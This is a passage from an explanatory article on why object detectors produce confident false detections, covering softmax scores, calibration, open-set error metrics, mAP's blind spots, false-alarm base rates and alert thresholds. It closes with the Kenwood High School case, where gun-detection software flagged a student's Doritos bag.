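Here p(a) is the share of images that contain the object, p(b) is the share that show that type of scene, and p(a, b) is the share with both. The result ranges from −1 if the object and scene never occur together to 1 if they always do, and is 0 if they occur together only as often as expected by chance. If each occurs in 10 per cent of images, the value is 0 when 1 per cent of images have both and about 0.54 when 5 per cent do.

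On the new backgrounds, missed targets rose by between 90 per cent (Deformable DETR) and 227 per cent (Faster R-CNN). Zlotnikov and colleagues then examined all candidate boxes, however low their scores. In the least suitable scenes, the share of objects with at least one well-placed candidate fell by 22.5 per cent, but where a candidate remained, its score fell by only 3.3 per cent on average, so the surroundings mainly affected whether a box formed. Lau and colleagues compared the probabilities of matching boxes before and after the change, which is a poor way to detect boxes that disappear. They also kept only the most confidently detected object in each image, whose box was probably the least likely to disappear.

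False detections fell by 33 to 61 per cent on the new backgrounds, but the researchers had deliberately chosen backgrounds in which a detector found no objects. The drop therefore does not show that strange surroundings protect against look-alikes. When a rescue drone searches the sea, the background itself can contain look-alikes such as buoys.

Using an object's surroundings can prevent some mistakes and cause others. A detector that relied more on surroundings might not mistake a shark in water for an airplane, but it might also miss a cow on a beach. If the camera angle contributed to the mistake at Inverness, as Pixellot said, the software probably used position in some way. It could have applied a rule that discards anything beyond the touchline, rather than a cue the network had learned.

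### What has changed in newer detectors

Detectors built on large pretrained networks now handle changes of style much better. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector built on a network trained on unlabelled images, with seven billion parameters compared with EfficientDet-D7's 52 million. The larger detector scored about 66 out of 100 on COCO and about the same on COCO-O, which shows the same classes in other forms, including paintings, cartoons and sketches. The five smaller detectors in *ContextShift* all lost about half of their score on COCO-O. A sketch has little natural texture, so the larger detector can hardly depend on texture alone. However, COCO-O contains only familiar classes, so a good score on it does not show how the detector would label an object outside those classes, such as a shark.

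Dependence on neighbouring objects has proved harder to remove. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the same NPMI formula to find which classes usually appear together in COCO. Toasters and microwaves often do, toasters and cars rarely, and toasters and giraffes never. They then compared scores for each class in typical and untypical contexts, such as a skateboard with a person and one with a cat. Co-DINO Swin-L, a large transformer-based detector, scored 5.4 points lower in untypical contexts, and OpenCLIP, a classifier trained on images and text, scored 11 points lower. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not narrow it. They also generated 5,523 artificial scenes to test pairs that never occur together in COCO's training images, and found the same problem.

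These newer tests mostly concern real targets in unusual surroundings or styles. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) looks at look-alikes and finds that models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text, often have trouble telling real objects from things that resemble them. CLIP is not a detector, but detectors that take their class names as text depend on similar links between images and words, so they may well have the same weakness.

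For some look-alikes, the image may not contain a better cue. *UAV-DETR* (2026) shows a frame in which two drones and a bird are so far away that all three appear as similar dark spots. Two transformer-based detectors found both drones and ignored the bird, while a third also ignored the bird but reported a drone in the haze. One frame is not enough to tell whether the successful detectors had learned a reliable difference between drones and birds.

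## Why the wrong object gets a high score

When a detector responds to a buoy, its owner sees only a box and a confidence score, not the cues the detector used. The network computes the score in two steps. Its earlier layers reduce the region to a list of features. For each class, the last layer multiplies every feature by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. The total is the class's raw score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A second formula then converts the raw scores into confidence scores between 0 and 1.

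Suppose a swimmer detector has only two outputs, "target" and "background", and none of its training images contained a buoy. In a much simplified version of its scoring, the buoy's roundness adds 2.5 to the raw score for "target" and its contrast with the water adds 1.5, for a total of 4.0. The buoy has no arms or shoulders, but their absence may not lower the score. The water around it gives "background" a raw score of 1.8.

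When each box can have only one class, the usual second formula is softmax. If z₁ to zₙ are the raw scores, the confidence score for class i is:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₙ)

For the buoy, this gives:

p(target) = e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^1.8) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 6.0) = 0.90

The result depends only on the gap between the two raw scores, here 2.2. Raw scores of −3.0 and −5.2 would also give 0.90, even though the network would have found little sign of either class. Softmax divides a total of one among the available classes, and this detector has no class for "something else". "Background" comes closest, but the network learned that class from the waves, foam and boats in its training images. If the designers had added a buoy class and the buoy had scored 6.0 on it, the same raw score for "target" would have given a confidence score of only 0.12.

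Other detectors use the sigmoid formula, which converts each raw score separately:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The sigmoid formula turns a raw score of 4.0 into 0.98 and one of −3.0 into 0.05. The scores do not have to add up to one, so the detector can give every class a low score and report nothing. But the buoy's raw score of 4.0 is still a by-product of training on other things, and the formula does not lower it.

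### Where the background goes

*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) sorts detectors by how they deal with everything outside their classes. Some of the earliest, such as OverFeat, had no background class. The probabilities of the known classes added up to one in every part of the image, so the detector had to assign even an empty patch of grass to one of those classes. This produced many false detections, and developers abandoned the design.

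Most two-stage detectors, including Faster R-CNN, add a background class and use softmax, but they can report an object even when "background" has a higher score. They compare each object class's score with the threshold separately and ignore the background score, because Dhamija and colleagues found that it was higher than the correct class's score even for known objects. A box with 0.4 for "swimmer" and 0.6 for "background" is therefore reported as a swimmer if the threshold is 0.3.

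RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, scores each class with its own sigmoid. This suits a box that contains a person on a chair with a cat on their lap, because all three classes can score highly at once. The early YOLO detectors also compute a separate "objectness" score, which their designers described as the probability that a box contains an object of a known class. Dhamija and colleagues found that this score was also high for many unknown objects. It was closer to a measure of whether the box contained any object at all, so a buoy would also get a high score.

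None of these designs avoids the problem, because no training set can cover every kind of object outside the detector's classes. Dhamija and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject objects it never saw in training. This is perhaps too strong, since detectors do ignore many such objects.

### What would make the score a probability

A score of 0.90 means a nine-in-ten chance that the box contains a swimmer only if the detector is calibrated. In a calibrated detector, about 90 per cent of all boxes with that score contain swimmers, and every other score matches the proportion of swimmers in the same way. Training pushes detectors towards calibration, as in the example of the mannequins, but neural networks are still often overconfident on familiar kinds of data.

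Calibration depends on the images as well as the detector. Suppose a rescue service tests its drone's detector on beach footage and gets 1,000 boxes with scores close to 0.90, of which 900 contain swimmers. The detector is well calibrated at that score. The service then flies the drone over a harbour and gets the same mix of 1,000 boxes, plus 500 around buoys that also score 0.90. Now only 60 per cent of the boxes (900 of 1,500) contain swimmers, although the network has not changed. Relabelling 0.90 as 0.60 would correct the score for this harbour but make it wrong for the beach. For the same reason, the 90 per cent score reported for the Kenwood alert does not mean that nine in ten such alerts would involve a gun.

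Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides all the raw scores by a constant T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the gap of 2.2 becomes 1.1 and the buoy's score falls from 0.90 to 0.75. But a swimmer with the same raw scores also falls to 0.75. In a detector with two outputs, temperature scaling never changes the order of the boxes, so any threshold that removes the buoy also removes every swimmer that scored no higher.

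Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as dogs and trucks, and measured its confidence on unfamiliar pictures. On new photographs of the same classes, it was right 91 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 0.95, so it was only slightly overconfident. On pictures of house numbers, where no answer could be right, its average confidence was still 0.80, and on blurred random noise it was 0.83. A confidence threshold that kept 95 per cent of the familiar photographs also let through 78 per cent of the house numbers.

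### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that, for a large family of networks built with ReLU, confidence can approach certainty on inputs that look nothing like the training data. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built with it divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a fixed weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

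The proof takes an input and multiplies all its values by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions, and none of them bends back on itself, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each class's raw score changes at its own constant rate, and the class with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead. With two classes, the leader's confidence is:

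p = 1 / (1 + e^−(aα + b))

Here a is the difference between the two rates and b is a constant. If a is 0.5 and b is zero, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 2, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. The result holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the region. Temperature scaling does not prevent it, because dividing the raw scores by T only makes a smaller, so α must be larger to reach the same confidence.

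The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limit how far a picture can be scaled. The researchers therefore also scaled up random noise, then forced the values back into the permitted range. The CIFAR-10 network gave more than 95 per cent confidence to 99.9 per cent of the resulting images. These tests used classifiers rather than detectors. The theorem also does not cover the attention layers in transformer detectors, which do not divide the input space in the way it requires.

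A photograph of a buoy is also not far from the training data in the theorem's sense, since most of it is ordinary sea. The result is more useful for ruling out the common assumption that a network's confidence naturally falls as its inputs become stranger. Confidence does fall in some other models. Hein and colleagues show this for a radial basis function network, which computes its scores from the distance between an input and its stored training examples. When the input is far from every example, the network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes. A ReLU network has no built-in measure of this distance.

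### Wilderness impact and absolute open-set error

Researchers need a way to measure how much harm unknown objects do to a detector. Dhamija and colleagues proposed wilderness impact, which compares precision with and without them. Let TP be the number of correct detections on images of known classes, FP the number of false detections on the same images, and U the number of extra false detections that unknown objects cause:

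closed-set precision = TP / (TP + FP)

open-set precision = TP / (TP + FP + U)

wilderness impact = closed-set precision / open-set precision − 1

When one precision is divided by the other, TP cancels out:

wilderness impact = (TP + FP + U) / (TP + FP) − 1 = U / (TP + FP)

The impact is the number of false detections on unknown objects divided by the number of all detections on known data. Suppose a detector makes 800 correct and 200 wrong detections on known data, then another 250 false detections on unknown objects. Its precision falls from 800/1,000, or 0.80, to 800/1,250, or 0.64. The impact is 250/1,000, or 0.25.

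The formula also shows what can distort the measure. Using twice as many images of unknown objects would roughly double U, and therefore the impact, even with the same detector. A detector that makes more false detections on familiar images gets a lower impact for the same U, because those errors increase the denominator. Comparisons therefore make sense only on the same images and at a fixed recall, often 0.8.

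Absolute open-set error is the number of unknown objects that a detector reports as one of its known classes. In the example it would be 250, if each false detection fell on a different object. It does not depend on how the detector performs on known classes, but it grows with the size of the test set. Montoya and colleagues therefore divide it by the number of annotated unknown objects and call the result normalised open-set error. If the test images contained 1,000 unknown objects, the normalised error would be 25 per cent.

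### From the first experiment to COCO-Open

Dhamija and colleagues were the first to set out a formal test for detectors on unknown objects. Their detectors had learned the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, an older public collection of photographs. These classes include cows and horses but not elephants, clocks, scissors or wrenches. In pictures of objects outside these classes, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet reported a cow with 0.77. These examples don't establish how often such high scores occur. Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv2 responded differently to unknown objects, but the researchers concluded that the problem was "far from being solved" for all of them.

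In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) give more recent figures from COCO-Open, a collection of 890 photographs with boxes around 4,943 objects from COCO's 80 classes and 1,853 objects of other kinds. They tested five methods based on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector. All five try to mark unknown objects as unknown, so an ordinary detector might well do worse.

| Method | Wilderness impact (per cent) | Absolute open-set error |
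|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 7.42 | 3,755 |
| CAT | 7.32 | 4,131 |
| PROB | 7.03 | 1,855 |
| HYP-OW | 5.96 | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT (their own) | 4.88 | 308 |

The paper gives no unit for the impact, but it must be a percentage. As a plain ratio, 7.42 would require about 29,000 false detections on unknown objects, but OW-DETR made only 3,755. An impact of 7.42 per cent would reduce a precision of 0.80 to 0.74. The absolute errors vary much more between methods, from 308 to 4,131. The highest figure is more than twice the number of annotated unknown objects, so the count apparently includes several boxes on the same object. It probably also includes boxes with low scores, which would never set off an alarm.

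Both measures also depend on how thoroughly the annotators worked. COCO-Open revises an earlier collection, COCO-Mixed, which had nearly the same number of photographs but only 433 boxes around unknown objects. CAT had an impact of 2.29 per cent and 1,343 absolute errors on COCO-Mixed, and both figures roughly tripled on COCO-Open. Zhang and colleagues also removed some ambiguous images and added boxes for known objects, but most of the increase probably came from labelling unknown objects that the earlier annotations had left out.

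The same paper has some evidence that most unknown objects get low scores, much like background. Zhang and colleagues compared the confidence scores that an ordinary Deformable DETR gave to known objects, unknown objects and background. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the scores in one group would have to shift to match those in another. The distance was 0.126 between unknown objects and background, but 0.405 between unknown and known objects. One likely reason is that many unknown objects, such as traffic cones, also appear without boxes in COCO's training photographs, where the detector learned to ignore them. A confident mistake such as a cow at 0.96 is then an exception, though the same look-alike can cause it repeatedly.

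### How similarity changes the error rate

An object's chance of becoming an exception depends partly on how closely it resembles a known class. Montoya and colleagues sorted images of unknown objects by how similar the objects were to the PASCAL VOC classes. The "near" group contains objects such as zebras, bears, beds and laptops, which resemble VOC's horses, dogs, couches and televisions. The "far" group contains objects without a close counterpart. For a third group, "farther", they took detectors trained on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes, and tested them on everyday photographs.

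The table shows the percentage of unknown objects in COCO images that each detector labelled as a known class. The published figures all come from detectors combined with a filter for unknown objects. The figures in the table are for filters that caught at most 3 per cent of these objects, so they should be close to the figures for the detectors alone.

| Detector | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
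| Faster R-CNN | 44.6 | 20.6 | 4.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 43.6 | 23.2 | 5.3 |
| RT-DETR | 23.8 | 7.5 | 28.6 |

All three detectors made about two to three times as many mistakes on near objects as on far ones. This is the cleanest comparison, because each detector had the same training for both groups. The pattern was similar on images from OpenImages, where Faster R-CNN's error rate was 35.0 per cent for near objects and 12.7 per cent for far ones.

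A false detection requires both a well-placed box and a class score above the threshold, and an object that resembles the target makes both more likely. A zebra's animal outline helps the detector place a box, and it has many of the features that raise the score for "horse". An object that resembles nothing in the training data often gets no box. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Faster R-CNN detected nothing in 36 per cent of the COCO images when trained on VOC, and in 45 per cent when trained on driving scenes.

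RT-DETR, a transformer detector, does not fit the trend in the last column. It labelled 28.6 per cent of the farther objects as known classes, more than five times the rate of either other detector, although all three had similar mean average precision on driving scenes (between 31 and 33 out of 100). On OpenImages, too, it made more mistakes on farther objects (20.6 per cent) than on far ones (16.4 per cent). The cause is unclear because the farther group differs in its training data as well as in similarity, and each detector used its own threshold. A designer therefore cannot assume that every detector will rarely mistake very strange objects for known classes.

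Similarity to the training images also mattered when Hein and colleagues tried to make their classifiers less confident on unfamiliar images. They trained the CIFAR-10 network to give equal probabilities to all ten classes on noise, including noise altered to produce the highest possible confidence. Its average confidence then fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on ordinary noise, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers. But it stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of other animals, vehicles and everyday things resemble the images the network was trained to classify.

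## Why standard tests do not reveal the mistake

RT-DETR made many mistakes on the strangest unknown objects, but its mean average precision (mAP), the score researchers usually use to compare detectors, did not reflect them. mAP does count false detections, though how much each one lowers the score depends on its rank among the other detections and on which images are in the test.

### From a ranked list to a score

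Bolya and colleagues describe the calculation. After matching boxes to annotated objects, the evaluator puts all detections of one class, from every test image, into a single list, sorted from highest to lowest confidence score. It then goes down the list, recalculating precision and recall after each entry and counting only the detections so far.

Precision can rise and fall along the list, so the evaluator smooths it by assigning each level of recall the highest precision found at that level or any higher one. Average precision is the area under the smoothed curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

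Suppose the test images contain ten swimmers and a detector finds them all. Each correct detection raises recall by 0.1, so average precision is the mean of ten smoothed precision values. If the detector scores a buoy above every swimmer, precision is 1/2 after the first swimmer, 2/3 after the second and 10/11 after the tenth. Smoothing raises the first nine values to 10/11, so average precision is 0.91.

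| False detections on buoys | Average precision | Share of all boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ranked above every swimmer | 0.91 | 91% |
| 1, ranked between the fifth and sixth swimmers | 0.95 | 91% |
| 10, ranked above every swimmer | 0.50 | 50% |
| 990, ranked below every swimmer | 1.00 | 1% |

In the last row, recall reaches 1.0 before the first buoy appears in the list, so the buoys cannot change the score. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *From COCO to COCO-FP* that a false detection lowers mAP only if it outscores some correct detections.

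If a detector scores every swimmer above every buoy, some alert threshold separates the two. But average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so the owner cannot use it to find that threshold. If the lowest swimmer scores 0.60 and the buoys score between 0.55 and 0.59, a threshold of 0.50 triggers alerts for all 990 buoys.

Montoya and colleagues say that the usual confidence threshold is the one that gives the highest mAP on familiar test images. Taken literally, this is a poor way to limit false alarms, because removing the lowest-scoring boxes can lower average precision but never raise it. A threshold that balances precision and recall would limit false alarms better, but only for the kinds of object in those images.

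Other summary scores have the same weakness. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examines systems that score surveillance frames for unusual events. Researchers usually judge these systems by AUC, the probability that a random unusual frame scores higher than a random normal one. At a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unusual frames, the median system raised 26,406 false alarms an hour, even on footage from the dataset it had been calibrated on. At ten frames a second, that is nearly three quarters of all frames.

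### What the test images leave out

High-scoring false detections lower average precision only if the test images contain something that causes them. COCO's makers searched for photographs of its 80 classes, and its 5,000 validation images contain 36,781 annotated objects, more than seven per image. A COCO photograph of a kitchen can be used to test whether a detector reports an airplane there, but not how it responds to a shark. Few of the images resemble the hours of empty corridor that a security camera records.

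Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters by adding 3,772 photographs that contain no COCO object. To find them, they ran a leading detector, Co-DETR, on the ImageNet collection, kept pictures in which it reported a COCO object with a score above 0.3, and checked them by hand. The pictures cover 50 categories, including dugongs, which detectors often report as bears. They left out categories that people might dispute, such as compasses, which look like clocks.

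The table gives mAP out of 100 at an overlap of 0.5.

| Detector | COCO | With the added images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.5 | 3.1 |
| YOLOv9-S | 63.4 | 56.6 | 6.8 |
| YOLOv5-X | 68.9 | 64.2 | 4.7 |
| YOLOX-X | 69.0 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| YOLOv9-E | 72.8 | 65.7 | 7.1 |
| DINO | 77.2 | 74.4 | 2.8 |

Because the added images contain no targets, the whole loss comes from false detections. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv9-S scored almost the same on COCO, but YOLOv9-S lost more than twice as much as Faster R-CNN. Most of the loss came from fairly confident mistakes. On COCO's stricter standard score, YOLOv9-E fell from 55.6 to 50.2, but recovered to 54.5 when the researchers removed every box in the added images that scored above 0.3.

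The pictures were chosen to provoke mistakes, so the drops in performance do not show how often a detector errs in ordinary use. The differences between detectors are more useful, and the original COCO test does not show them.

Averaging over classes hides errors too. If the average precision of one class out of 80 falls from 0.60 to 0.20, mAP falls by only 0.005. *LFA* (2026), which tries to predict a detector's errors on the road, avoids mAP because averaging by class can mask individual missed objects. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), two detectors met an overall target of raising an alarm on 95 per cent of images with fire or smoke, but they raised one on only 91 to 92 per cent of images with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire.

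### How many points background errors cost

TIDE, a toolbox by Bolya and colleagues, corrects one type of error at a time and recalculates the detector's score to estimate how much that type lowers it. If the error is a background error, meaning a box where nothing is annotated, TIDE deletes the box. Bolya and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN on COCO at two levels of required overlap.

| | Overlap of 0.5 | Overlap of 0.9 |
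|---|---|---|
| mAP | 61.7 | 12.0 |
| Gain from correcting missed objects | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Gain from correcting badly placed boxes | 6.2 | 55.1 |
| Gain from deleting background errors | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gain from correcting wrong classes | 3.3 | 0.2 |

COCO's standard score averages results over ten overlap levels from 0.5 to 0.95, so it depends far more on how well boxes fit than on whether the detector mistakes look-alikes for its target. The detector's output is the same in both columns, but background errors lower the score by 4.1 points in one and by almost nothing in the other. The gains from correcting each type of error do not add up to the total points lost, because correcting several types together raises the score by more than the sum of correcting each alone.

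Some of those 4.1 points come from problems in the annotations. Bolya and colleagues examined the 100 most confident background errors and attributed 57 to faulty or ambiguous annotations, such as unboxed doughnuts. A researcher who finds a confident false detection in COCO therefore has good reason to suspect the annotations first, which makes it easier to dismiss a real look-alike error. Background error nearly vanished on Cityscapes and LVIS, two densely annotated collections, although the LVIS test also ignores many false detections.

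Newer detectors still have the problem. Liu and colleagues applied TIDE to Mask R-CNN, RTMDet and YOLOv9, whose standard COCO scores rise from 40.1 to 55.6. Other types of error shrank as the scores improved, but background errors stayed high. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector for small objects in drone footage. The detector reduced the points lost to background errors from 8.1 to 6.4. Only missed objects lowered its score more, by 10.2 points.

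Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, may require a different evaluation method. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) could not calculate mAP because the models gave boxes without confidence scores. It counted the errors of each type instead, giving every false box equal weight.

### Rare targets among millions of frames

Even a detector that almost never errs can produce mostly false alarms if real targets are rare enough. Suppose a school district connects 7,000 cameras to a gun detector that checks one frame a second from each camera for ten hours a day, or 252 million frames a day. If it raises a false alarm on one frame in ten million, the district gets about 25 false alarms a day. If a real gun appears in view once every 200 days, there are about 5,000 false alarms for each true one. For false alarms to be no more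 common than true ones, the detector could raise only one in about 50 billion frames.

Ordinary test sets are too small to check such a rate. If a detector raises false alarms on a share r of frames, the chance of seeing none in n independent frames is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so a clean result on n frames shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that r is below 3/n. A detector that raises no false alarms on 5,000 test images could still raise about 150,000 a day in this district. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, testers would need some 30 million frames without a false alarm.

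The number of cameras comes from Baltimore County, Maryland, whose schools use the Omnilert software that raised the alert at Kenwood High School. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) puts the number at more than 7,000, while The Baltimore Banner cites 9,500 from the state inspector general's report. The other figures in the example are assumptions, but the inspector general found a similar imbalance. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts they passed on to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police.

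Based on these figures, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects appear to have led to a police call. The Banner says staff received thousands of alerts. If they received only 2,000, and the 96 per cent applies to the whole period, the software flagged about 50,000 objects, or nearly 70 a day. The 25 a day in the example may therefore be too low for the software alone.

A lawsuit over the Kenwood incident alleges that more than 99 per cent of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the inspector general's figures do not establish this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Mistaking a replica that looks exactly like a gun for a real one is arguably a different kind of error from mistaking a snack bag for a gun, but neither object calls for armed police.

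The security industry has long known about this imbalance. In *The Ratio of False to Valid Alerts is Key* (2009), IPVM, a publication that covers video surveillance, discusses software for spotting abandoned bags. People in public places put their bags down all the time, so the software raises several false alerts a day, while a real bomb might appear once a decade. Three false alerts a day would add up to about 11,000 for each bomb. Bosch, which makes security cameras, notes in a white paper that even one intruder in three months is a lot, whereas video analytics can easily raise many alarms a day.

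### Fixed cameras repeat their mistakes

The estimate of 25 false alarms a day assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But a fixed camera records the same rock or sign in 36,000 frames over a ten-hour day. If low sun makes one sign look like a gun for an hour each afternoon, that camera alone produces 3,600 false detections a day, more than 140 times the estimate for all 7,000 cameras. Software that merges consecutive detections would reduce them to one alert, but the alert would return the next afternoon.

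An installer's story in IPVM describes a site where four cameras reliably reported anything bigger than a raccoon. A deer visited one side of the site every morning and every night, and each visit set off two cameras, which made four alerts a day, or 120 a month. The installer at first welcomed the deer as a free test of the system, but the customer counted each alert as a false alarm and found the number unacceptable.

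Repeated views also make a test look larger than it is. Statisticians estimate the number of independent observations that a grouped sample is worth with this formula:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

n is the number of frames, m is the number from each camera, and ρ measures how alike the results from one camera are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A day's footage from 100 cameras gives 3.6 million frames, but if ρ is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 200 independent frames. Adding another day from the same cameras barely changes the number of equivalent independent frames, while adding another 100 cameras doubles it.

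A few researchers account for having many frames of the same fire. *AI4Fire* (2026) tests whether general AI models can spot wildfire smoke in 224 frames from 28 camera sequences. Because the sequences show only 17 fires, it groups the frames by fire when calculating margins of error. In the study of fire and smoke detectors, several false alarms from both detectors came from fixed hillside cameras, where the box marked a small spot near the horizon. The researchers could not tell whether some of these spots were distant smoke that nobody had labelled. Longer footage might settle this, since smoke would drift or clear but a rock would stay in place.

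### False alarms per camera per day

A better test would run the detector on footage from the cameras it will be used with, including long stretches with no target, different weather and all times of day. The evaluator would fix the alert threshold beforehand and report both false alarms per camera per day and recall at that threshold, because a detector that never raises an alarm would have no false alarms but would miss every target. Real guns or drowning swimmers will rarely appear in such footage, so measuring recall requires staged scenes.

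Security buyers already think in terms of false alarms per day. IPVM's *Do Video Analytics Work?* notes that manufacturers may say a system works if an alarm sounds when someone crosses a perimeter, while a security manager might accept no more than three false alarms a day from ten cameras, or 0.3 per camera per day. No US federal agency tracks the use of AI weapon detection, according to Education Week (2026), so schools cannot look up such figures in a national record.

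Some benchmarks come close to revealing the mistake. ActEV, a competition for finding activities in surveillance video, compares systems by how often they miss an activity when each raises 0.1 false alarms per minute of video, according to *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023). That rate amounts to 144 false alarms a day for each camera and each type of activity, which is 480 times what IPVM's security manager would accept.

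In 2020, developers reported that their prototype for detecting smoke in wildfire camera images usually found a fire within 15 minutes of ignition and averaged less than one false positive per camera per day. A network of 1,000 such cameras could still produce hundreds of false alarms a day.

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) shows how much footage such a test needs. Its detector is designed to detect tampering, such as a covered lens. With fixed thresholds, it raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of footage without tampering. By the same 3/n rule, this shows only that the false alarm rate is below 0.33 an hour, or 7.9 per camera per day. A simpler method that compares successive frames raised 0.116 false alarms an hour on ordinary footage, but 41.9 on footage with bad weather, camera shake and other disturbances. The ordinary clips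 averaged 94 seconds, too short to include something like a deer that returns every morning.

An owner with many cameras can easily collect enough footage. A district with 7,000 cameras records 30 million frames in about 71 minutes, and could run the detector on them before connecting it to any alarm. But an hour of footage from one morning shows each scene in only one light, so the trial would have to last for weeks to catch a sign that looks like a gun only in the afternoon sun.

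## The alert threshold and the human reviewer

A trial on the owner's own cameras shows how many false alarms each threshold would cause. To choose a threshold, the owner must also decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed target. Let p be the probability that a box contains a target, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Then:

expected cost of alerting = (1 − p) × F

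expected cost of not alerting = p × M

Alerting is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the rule is:

alert when p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the alert threshold should be 0.5. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, the threshold should be 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. About 999 in 1,000 boxes that score just above this lower threshold are false alarms, but the owner should still want to see them. A large number of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that someone chose the threshold badly.

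The harm counted for a miss, M, should include only the harm that an alert could have prevented. If an alert would stop only one school shooting in ten, M is a tenth of the harm of a shooting, and the threshold in the example rises to about 1 per cent.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. According to Matthews, Baltimore County allocated $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, whose staff review detections before the schools see them. If the software flags about 25,000 objects a year, in line with the earlier estimate of 50,000 over two years, each review costs about $22. Sending armed police to a teenager with a snack costs far more money and does other harm too. An owner therefore needs a low threshold for showing a picture to a reviewer and a much higher one for calling the police. Suppose a review counts as 1 unit of harm, a needless armed stop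 as 1,000 and a missed gun as 100,000. The first threshold is then about a 0.001 per cent probability that the object is a gun, and the second about 1 per cent. Someone who thinks a needless armed stop is ten times worse than that would raise the second threshold to about 9 per cent.

All of this assumes that the confidence score is a true probability for the owner's cameras. Very low scores are especially hard to check. If one in 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.001 contained a gun, a tester would need about 10,000 such boxes to expect ten guns, and few schools have footage of ten real guns. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the owner would get about 100 times as many false alarms per gun as the rule was meant to allow.

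A look-alike can also score too high for any sensible threshold to exclude it. The lawsuit over the Kenwood alert alleges that the software gave a 90 per cent probability of a gun. Only a threshold above 0.90 would have stopped that alert. Under the rule, such a threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is more than nine times as bad as a missed gun. The people who reviewed the alert therefore had to catch the mistake.

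### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was outside the school with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged what he was holding. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that its monitoring team reviewed an image, verified it because it "closely resembled a gun being held", and forwarded it to the school district within seconds. The team also sent a short video and the camera's location.

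Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 pm. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and an official from the county police reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

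Police pointed guns at Allen, ordered him to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the bag. "I was just holding a Doritos bag", he said in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025), a CNN story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He said he had held the bag with two hands and one finger out, and had wondered whether he was about to die.

Omnilert expressed regret but told CNN that the process "functioned as intended: to prioritize safety and awareness through rapid human verification". This fairly describes the first two minutes if the product is a detector plus a chain of reviewers, because one of the reviewers stopped the alert. The statement also implies that the process can work as intended when both the detector and Omnilert's own monitor are wrong.

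The company and the student disagree about whether the picture appears to show a gun. Omnilert's spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the object still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it is not one, and blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it. Allen, who says police showed him the image, said, "In no sort of way did that look like a gun". Outsiders cannot judge because the company, citing its privacy policy, has not released the image.

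### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained about the system. Its report, quoted in The Baltimore Banner, says that Omnilert "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". The report attributes the alert to the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle". Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle. Matthews adds that the findings mention the object's reflective properties, which fits the company's remark about lighting.

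These explanations are compatible, since the hand and the bag were probably in the same box. To find out which mattered more, someone would have to rerun the detector with the bag or the hand blanked out, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues did with the cat that a detector had called a zebra. The quoted findings don't include such a test.

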